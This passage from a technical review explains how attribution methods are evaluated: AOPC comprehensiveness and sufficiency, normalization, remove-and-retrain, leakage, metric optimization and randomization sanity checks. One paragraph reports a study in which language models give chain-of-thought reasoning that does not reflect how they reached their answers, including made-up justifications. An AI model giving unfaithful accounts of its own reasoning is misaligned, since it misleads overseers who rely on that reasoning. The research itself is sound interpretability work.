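f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, the correct attribution is the list of weights: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4. Removing the features one at a time in order of importance (x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃) lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0. Comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75. For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove the features in the reverse order, so that the top-ranked ones stay longest. The total drops are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50.

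The second linear model, f₂, has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing its features in the correct order gives falls of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. The reverse order gives 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.35. The attributions for f₁ and f₂ are both perfect, but f₂ gets better scores on both measures because it concentrates its weight on one feature.

These results depend only on the order of the scores, which *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also notes for deletion and insertion. An attribution that gave f₁'s features scores of 2, 3, 1 and 400 would also get 0.75, even though it greatly overstates x₄. A good AOPC is evidence about which features matter more, but not about how much more.

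Interactions between features also change what is possible. Edin and colleagues compare two models whose inputs are each 0 or 1:

- The OR model, f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄), earns each part of its output if at least one feature in the pair is 1.
- The AND model, f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄), earns each part only if both features in the pair are 1.

Removing one feature from the OR model doesn't change the output, because the other feature in its pair is enough to preserve the pair's contribution. Removing x₁ and x₂ first makes the output fall fastest, with total drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 after each removal, an average of 0.60. Removing one feature from each pair, then the other feature from the pair that contributes less, makes it fall slowest. The drops are then 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, an average of 0.325. In the AND model, removing one feature eliminates its pair's whole contribution.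 Removing x₁ and then x₃ gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. Even the slowest order, which removes the smaller pair first, averages 0.65.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Average for a random order | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (linear, spread out) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| f₂ (linear, concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| f₃ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
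| f₄ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The highest possible AOPC on the OR model is 0.60, a value that no order of features can produce on the AND model. By the same arithmetic, random attribution scores get an average AOPC of 0.83 on the AND model, which is higher than a perfect attribution gets on the OR model.

Subtracting the random average helps a little, since it shows that a score of 0.83 on the AND model is no better than random. But scores still can't be compared across models, because the perfect attribution beats random by 0.125 on f₁ and by 0.275 on f₂.

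### Normalized AOPC

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to report where a score falls between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give a perfect order a score of 0, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest. Suppose an attribution of f₁ mistakenly ranks x₁ above x₂. Removing the inputs in that order gives falls of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so AOPC is 0.725. The normalized value is (0.725 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.90. On f₂, the same AOPC would normalize to (0.725 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.68. After normalization, perfect attributions of both linear models get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

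Where features interact, a normalized score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution is wrong. Shapley values for the AND model are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄, which seems a fair division. Removing features in that order takes out x₁ and x₂ first, but the second removal doesn't change the output because the first has already eliminated the pair's contribution. The AOPC is 0.85, and the normalized value is 0.73. To score 1, an attribution would have to rank x₃ or x₄ above one of the two more important features.

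Finding the limits takes the most computation. The exact version tries every order, which means 24 orders for four features and about 479 million for twelve. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time. At each step, it extends each partial order with every remaining feature and keeps only the best B results. The search runs once to find the highest AOPC and once to find the lowest.

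A narrow beam can miss the true limit. With B = 1 on the OR model, all four possible first removals leave the output unchanged, so the program may happen to remove x₃ first. If so, it next removes x₄, the only remaining feature whose removal immediately lowers the output, and reports a highest AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues therefore double B until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that the models for that task contain many features that must be removed together before the output changes, but they did not verify this.

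Their experiments covered twelve small language models, with 66 to 124 million parameters, that classify reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences. They computed the exact limits of AOPC for several models on 339 very short reviews. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

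They then scored eight attribution methods on longer texts, with and without normalization, and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods within a model. For rankings of models, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1.0 for sufficiency. The 0.25 comes from the news dataset, for which they had only three models, so a single swap in the ranking changes the coefficient a lot. The overall pattern is expected from the formula, because for one model and one input, normalization rescales the scores without changing the order of the methods. Their order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs.

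So plain AOPC remains usable for choosing an attribution method for one model, which is what someone studying a single retina network needs, though Edin and colleagues say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. However, they consider conclusions drawn from comparing plain AOPC across models unsafe. They found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that made such comparisons, for instance to argue that a training method makes a model easier to explain.

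Scores can still differ between models after normalization. DecompX, an attribution method designed for transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues guess that the second model fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well.

The computation required probably explains much of the reluctance to normalize. With 512 words or word pieces and B = 5, the search needs up to about 1.3 million runs of the model, compared with 512 for a plain AOPC. The search took around ten minutes per text on a fast GPU with a 110-million-parameter model, and the time grows in proportion to model size.

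### Removal scores in recent work

AOPC is still a standard measure, mostly used without normalization. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on four models that read scanned documents such as forms and receipts. Its summary score is the AOPC from removing inputs in the attribution's order minus the AOPC from removing them in a random order. The paper ranks the methods separately for each combination of model and dataset and then averages the ranks, which avoids the problem of differing scales. Occlusion did best on faithfulness overall. Attention weights also came near the top, although they did poorly in the study by DeYoung and colleagues, so a method that does well on one kind of model may not do well on another.

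In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after pruning. They removed up to 16 attention layers, which combine information from different words, from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At each stage, they measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and of an approximation of Shapley values. Accuracy often held up while the faithfulness scores got worse, and the researchers conclude that pruning can make models harder to interpret.

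Their formulas for the two measures contain no normalization, although two of the researchers also worked on *Normalized AOPC*. Pruning changes the model, so it may also change the limits on its scores. If pruning led a model to spread its reliance over more words, comprehensiveness would drop even for a perfect attribution, just as it does between f₂ and f₁. The changed scores therefore don't establish whether the attributions became less accurate.

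*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* use the logarithm of the answer's probability rather than the probability itself. They remove one to five words or word pieces from short texts and 1 to 5% of long ones. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 counts the same as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001, so these scores are not comparable with those based on plain probabilities.

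*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These randomly set some of the numbers that represent each word to zero, instead of deleting whole words. For soft comprehensiveness, the higher a word's score, the more of its numbers are set to zero. The size of the scores therefore affects the result, so an attribution that inflated one word's score might now get a different mark from the correct one.

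Schinagl and colleagues go furthest and train a second network to draw maps that score well on both deletion and insertion. Sorting pixels by score is not differentiable, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. Good scores for these maps are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same scores for a method designed without reference to the test.

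## Objections to removal tests

A removal test assumes that the output falls because the model has lost evidence it was using. But a photograph with patches greyed out is unlike the model's training data, so the output can fall even if the patches cover nothing the model was using.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is a status light that equals 1 in every training example. Multiplying by x₂ has no effect in training, and x₂ carries no information because it is constant. Yet overwriting x₂ with 0 makes the output 0, just as overwriting x₁ with 0 does. That change matters to someone worried about the light failing, but it doesn't reflect a loss of evidence.

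### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this kind of damage can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because its training had included nothing like them.

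Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model, and use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
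4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

Under this test, a faster drop in accuracy means a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three image collections, which requires training 1,350 networks under this procedure.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order at every level. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But squaring the maps before averaging them and taking their variance both beat the random order by a wide margin.

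The researchers also tested ROAR on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed all twelve uninformative features.

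Researchers can find this flaw without knowing which pixels matter. The comparison needs only a random ordering of the pixels, the true labels and a second round of training, so a team working on retinal photographs could run it too.

Retraining has its own problem, though, because it tests a different network from the one the attribution describes. In Janzing and colleagues' model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the two features are always equal, and a faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If a tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ instead and accuracy doesn't change, which makes the faithful attribution look worthless.

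Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ. They argue that a fall in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels were informative to the original model, while no fall can mean either that the pixels were useless or that other pixels carry the same information. The first inference is unreliable when the original model is poor. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give a proof with two features, where the label equals x₁ and x₂ is noise. Half of the attributions rank x₁ first and half rank x₂ first, depending on the model. Replacing them all with one that always ranks x₁ first improves the ROAR score but removes all the information the attributions carried about the model. In the terms used earlier, ROAR tends to favour data-directed correctness.

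### When the holes give away the answer

A retrained model can also learn from where the holes are. Let x₁ be the answer, either 1 or −1, and let x₂ and x₃ be coin tosses that also come out as 1 or −1. A useless attribution method ranks x₂ first whenever the answer is 1 and x₃ first whenever it is −1. The tester keeps only the top-ranked feature and sets the others to 0:

| Answer | What remains of the input |
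|---|---|
| 1 | (0, coin toss, 0) |
| −1 | (0, 0, coin toss) |

The remaining number is random, but its position always reveals the answer. A model retrained on these inputs therefore reaches 100% accuracy, which makes the attribution look perfectly sufficient even though it never ranked x₁ highest.

When the tester removes the top-ranked features instead, the leak lowers the scores of good attributions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the object's side, and the retrained model can use the hole's position to classify the image correctly. The map then scores poorly because accuracy stays high.

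They then checked how much real masks, which record the pixels a tester removed but not their colours, reveal about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on the masks from one attribution method reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. This check works on any task with labels, familiar or not. But high accuracy doesn't show that a method is encoding the class in its masks, because the masks of a method that faithfully marks the important pixels may also trace the outline of the object.

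Rong and colleagues' fix, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four adjacent neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When some neighbours are missing too, the averages depend on one another, so a program solves for all the missing pixels together.

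Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and by removing the lowest-scoring first. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it, which cut the time for testing one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Agreement between two versions of a test is only indirect evidence that either is right, since both could share a bias. But a correlation of −0.01 meant that at least one version was wrong, or that they were measuring different things.

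### Training on random holes

Another way to stop the leak is to train one model on inputs with random features removed and use it to test every attribution method. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) does this. In the coin-toss example, x₂ would be kept equally often with either answer during training, so its position would carry no information about the answer. Accuracy on the features the attribution selects would be 50%, as it should be.

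*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model under study, training it a little further on inputs with random parts missing. The test then removes a random portion of the top-ranked features, but never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

Researchers checked F-Fidelity and other removal tests on attribution maps whose correct ranking was known in advance. They made these by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into maps from an established method, on the reasoning that more noise makes a map worse. They then scored each test's ranking on a scale from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (correct). For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, removing the top-ranked pixels scored −0.81 without retraining and −0.99 with ROAR, while F-Fidelity scored 0.60. When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels and removed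 the others, all the tests ranked the maps correctly, and on short film reviews even plain removal did. How badly a test misorders the maps therefore depends heavily on the data and on whether the top-ranked features are removed or kept. Anyone can repeat the experiment on their own task, provided that the starting map is better than noise, since otherwise there is no correct order to recover.

The fine-tuned model still differs slightly from the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes this difference by masking words while fine-tuning the model that people will use. This did not lower the performance of RoBERTa, a language model, on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked text was no longer off-distribution. The method helps someone who is building a model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

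### Leaving out the evidence against

Random holes don't prevent a second kind of leak, in which the attribution drops the evidence against one answer. Suppose that two medical tests are each right 80% of the time, independently, and that they disagree about a patient. Given both results, the model assigns each diagnosis a probability of 50%. Most attribution methods explain one chosen class at a time, so if the evaluator asks for the attribution of the true diagnosis, the test that supports it ranks highest. Keeping only that test raises the model's probability for the true diagnosis to 80%, even though half of the evidence has been removed.

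Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen to any test that computes attributions for the true label. They also prove that features chosen by a method with no access to the label cannot, on average, predict it better than the full input does. Testers can therefore check for leakage without knowing the subject. If the kept features predict the labels better than the full input does, the labels have leaked or the model making the predictions is badly fitted.

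Using the predicted class instead of the true class removes the leak on average, but individual explanations can still overstate the prediction. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge note containing "pt denies chest pain" and a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If an explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. A removal test would give that explanation a negative sufficiency score, which counts as excellent under the usual convention.

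A doctor who reads "chest pain" can go back to the note and look for a negation. Jethani and colleagues mention a network that predicts diabetes from electrocardiograms, where practitioners don't yet know which part of the signal is informative, so a reader wouldn't know what the equivalent of a missing "denies" would look like. They propose comparing the probabilities of all the answers before and after removal, and preferring attributions that keep them close. In the example with two tests, keeping either one moves the probabilities from 50/50 to 80/20, so this comparison ranks the two choices equally.

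### Optimizing the score

Computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires an input, a model and an attribution. Every attribution method already has the input and the model, so Zhou and Shah (2022) conclude in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that a program can search for the attribution with the best score. They call such a metric solvable. A classifier can't search for the most accurate prediction in this way, because it doesn't have the labels that people use to score its predictions.

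Zhou and Shah subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single score, then used beam search to find the highest-scoring ranking of the words in film-review sentences. The search reached 0.720, while LIME, the best of five established methods, reached 0.649 and took slightly longer. They ask why anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality would keep using LIME.

The usual answer is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. The search also did best on a related measure, the share of words that a tester must remove before the classifier changes its decision, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. It kept its lead when they shuffled the rankings slightly, which suggests that its advantage didn't depend on a few unusual model outputs.

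Their last check gives the metric less support. They planted sentences that gave away the label, so they knew which words the model had to use. When the planted sentences marked both classes, the search ranked 67% of the planted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion and 70% for plain gradients. Yet plain gradients had the worst removal score of all the real methods, 0.218. The search matched or beat every other method in other versions of the experiment, so this isn't a general failure, but in this version a large lead on the removal score did not carry over to finding the planted words.

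Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimize the insertion and deletion curves for images. Searching through pixel orders for every image would take too long, so they train a second network to produce the attribution maps. For each training image, they pick a random number k, leave only the k highest-scoring pixels visible, and adjust the second network, but not the classifier, to raise the classifier's output for its original prediction.

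They trained this system, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four classifiers. The score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE, even though it was built to do well on this score. Møller and colleagues suspect it fell behind because it predicts a map in one pass and, once trained, no longer checks the map against the classifier's output.

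A map with the best possible score is correct by definition if the question is which pixels to delete to make the output fall fastest. In the same sense, occlusion perfectly answers how much the output changes when one word is removed. Zhou and Shah point out that one can turn any attribution method into a metric on which it always scores best, by scoring other methods on their distance from it.

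Scoring best on a removal test is not enough to make an attribution faithful. In the AND model of the previous section, the order with the best AOPC ranks a feature with a Shapley value of 0.15 above one with a value of 0.35. The best-scoring map also depends on the baseline. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when the testers replaced the removed features with zeros and 0.261 when they used a blur. A removal score therefore defines a best attribution for each baseline, and calling any of them correct requires a separate argument.

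A person who receives only the map and its score can't tell that somebody optimized the map for that score. A strange map might raise suspicion on a familiar task, but on an unfamiliar one, the tester has to ask how the developers made the map and then use a test whose answer the developers didn't have.

### Unequal losses of information

One soft version of sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that hands out high scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how badly this can distort a comparison. They studied decoder-only models, the kind that write text one word or word piece at a time, as most chatbots do. On film reviews with the model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18.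 The random scores beat all six established methods on sufficiency, 0.132 to at most 0.089. (In this version of the measure, higher is better.)

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose method A gives half the words of a 100-word text a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, so it keeps 50 words on average. Method B gives the same halves 0.64 and 0.04, so it keeps 34. With π = 0.5, method A needs no change (α = 1), and method B needs α = 0.5, a square root. Since √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.04 = 0.2, the two methods now have identical scores and get the same test result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

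After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. The comprehensiveness results are less clear. Random scores ranked first of the nine methods on short film-review sentences with Mistral. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, but on Llama that average depends heavily on one of the five datasets, where the values are several times larger than on the others. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth. The correction makes the amounts of text comparable, but the altered text is still just as off-distribution, as the researchers note.

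In images, the same number of pixels can hold very different amounts of information. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained the model. Accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the model, but a scattered pixel can nearly be inferred from its neighbours.

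Blurring a map can improve its score. Song and colleagues blurred finished maps without consulting the model again, so the blurring could not add information about the model. The blurred map did better in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, though often by a small amount. This result also casts doubt on the winning methods in Hooker and colleagues' study, which tended to remove whole objects, while the losing methods removed scattered pixels. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, however, ROAR gave better scores to noisier Grad-CAM maps, so a simple correction for blur will not fix the scores. On any task, a tester can run a blurred copy of each map through the same test. If the copy scores better than the original, a lead of that size over another method is little evidence that the map describes the model better.

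### When either feature is enough

Zhou and Shah give the example of the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Under a test that removes one word at a time, none of the three adjectives matters, as with a pair of features in the OR model. But keeping any one of them may be enough for the classifier's decision, so each matters a great deal under a test of sufficiency. Both results are accurate, but a single score per word can't express both.

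Tests that keep removing features do better, because the output falls once all three adjectives are gone. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. But the drop comes when the last adjective is removed, and the curve doesn't show which earlier removals made it possible.

English speakers can guess that the three adjectives belong together and remove them as a group. With a retinal photograph, nobody knows which patches duplicate each other. Dividing the photograph into 1,000 patches gives 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to try. Human knowledge helps expose this flaw more than any other described here, and a tester without that knowledge may never try the right group.

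Redundancy may also explain a strange result about the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. One common test removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A larger change should mean that the answer depended on the written steps. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this measure with human judgements of 633 pieces of reasoning. When a faithful piece and an unfaithful piece were picked at random, the measure gave the faithful one the higher score 34.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 33.3% when the model's answer was correct.

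The researchers suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, while an answer given with a made-up justification may depend more on that justification. The removal scores alone did not reveal the reversal. It was found because people had labelled the reasoning, and there would be no such labels for a task that people can't follow. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of texts, where they had given the model a hint and checked whether its answer changed. That check doesn't require anyone to judge the reasoning.

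## Sanity checks and other properties a correct attribution must have

Removal tests try to measure how good an attribution is, while sanity checks only try to catch attributions that cannot be right. Someone who can't work out 3,417 × 3,417 can still reject an answer ending in 4, because 7 × 7 = 49 and the product has to end in 9. An answer ending in 9 could still be wrong. Similarly, someone who doesn't know which parts of a retinal photograph matter can still know that a correct attribution map depends on the network. If the map stays the same when the network is replaced with one that works quite differently, it cannot be a correct map of the first network.

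A sanity check tests whether an attribution has a property that every correct attribution must have. An attribution can pass and still be wrong.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks. The model randomization test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
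3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

For Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, to find out which layers each method depends on.

The data randomization test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of those labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing them, so it does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map for a CT scan is the same whether the network was trained on true or random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

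Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels on the same scale as Kendall's coefficient, and computed it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and HOG, which compares the directions of their edges.

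Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug, which had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. With the paper's own code, the maps still didn't respond to randomizing the last layer.

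The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost immediately.

The maps that most resembled edge-detector output came from guided backpropagation and its variants. Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to explain why outlines can appear without any learning. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby responses are positive. The pattern of positive responses is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. For this network, though, a map of outlines correctly shows the gradient.

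### Noise that passes

A program could ignore the image, convert the network's weights into a single number, and use that number to seed a random number generator that outputs a map of noise as its "attribution". Any change to the weights produces an unrelated map, so the program passes both tests with the best score anyone could expect, although its maps contain no information about what the network does with the image.

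Real attribution methods can benefit from noise too, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out. When two patches have the same average score, their SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in each patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009. If the patches are fairly alike, with a covariance of 0.04, SSIM is 0.0809 / 0.1009 = 0.80. If they are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and SSIM falls to about 0.01. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps can look more sensitive to the weights than they are. Someone who tuned an attribution method to do well on this test could end up making it noisier.

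The noise program would fail a different check, which reorders the units inside a layer along with their connections. This changes the list of weights but none of the model's outputs, so a faithful attribution has to stay the same, but the noise changes completely.

*Unifying VXAI* lists a related check, in which the tester shifts the inputs by a constant and adjusts the model to cancel the shift. For example, the original model could be f(x) = 2x, and the adjusted copy could receive x + 10 and subtract 10 before doubling. At x = 3, both output 6. The gradient is 2 for both, but gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the original and 2 × 13 = 26 for the copy. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives 6 and 26, but if the tester moves the copy's baseline to 10, it gives 6 for both. *Unifying VXAI* counts any change in the explanation as unwanted sensitivity, but with integrated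 gradients the change may only mean that the tester forgot to shift the baseline.

Another safeguard is to compare the random networks' maps with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network, using five randomized copies. For forecasts of Hurricane Laura, the random networks' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's maps. The noise program would not produce this gap, because all its maps are equally unrelated. But a correct attribution may not produce it either. For example, the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and two random lists are as unrelated to each other as to the trained one.

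### When a correct attribution fails

A failed test is conclusive only if the maps stayed the same and a correct map would have changed. In *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of the work by Adebayo's group, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) dispute that the maps stayed the same for integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. When the scores are compared by absolute value, these shared zeros rank lowest in both maps and count as agreement. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

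When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation after randomization fell to 0. When they dropped the signs and left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights, is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.42. Some similarity is legitimate, because a correct score for a pixel's contribution should depend partly on the pixel's value.

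Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the input multiplier. For photographs, the SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost half as large without it. For sentences from film reviews, similarity after randomization was close to zero with or without it. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and users add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so little of the input's pattern survives. The same method can therefore seem to fail the sanity check on photographs and pass it on text.

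In 2026, the choice of similarity measure can still determine whether a method passes or fails a randomization test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a network for medical images with built-in attribution maps, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomization, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance is 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of relevance propagation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 after the last three layers were randomized, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.

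A correct map may also change little between a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both halves. This was true of both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, and both methods also passed the test on digits with added shapes.

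Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. They conclude that the test, carried out properly, may be too weak to separate the methods. Their objection is harder to rule out on an unfamiliar task, because nobody knows whether a random network would respond to the same parts of the image.

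Binder and colleagues add that randomizing a network's top layers leaves its trained lower layers intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map should give the lake low scores both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. If one unit is ten times as active as another, the weights above them are random, and the stronger unit contributes positively, the weaker one contributes more only about 3% of the time.

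Some networks, such as ResNet, also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful attribution map should therefore have stayed much the same.

The researchers started from two tests that disagreed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a removal test with blurred patches, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three under randomization. Several of the researchers had helped invent relevance propagation, and removal tests also have faults, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is misleading. Their arguments about noise and unchanged layers hold whichever test it is. They recommend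 using randomization only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### A failure with a proof

Sixt and colleagues show that some failures are real. They studied methods that pass scores back through the network by special rules, including a version of relevance propagation in which each unit distributes its score only to inputs that contributed positively.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to that unit's neighbour. An explanation of class A starts with scores of (1, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. An explanation of class B starts with (0, 1) and reaches (0.496, 0.504) after three layers, so the two explanations are nearly identical even though they are for different classes.

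Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long chain of such steps always converges on a single pattern, and the last layers can change only its scale. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image were almost identical. Across 200 images, the methods with this problem produced nearly the same map for the true class and a randomly chosen one (an SSIM close to 1, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the others). DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores mix, was the only modified method to pass, and plain gradients don't have the problem either.

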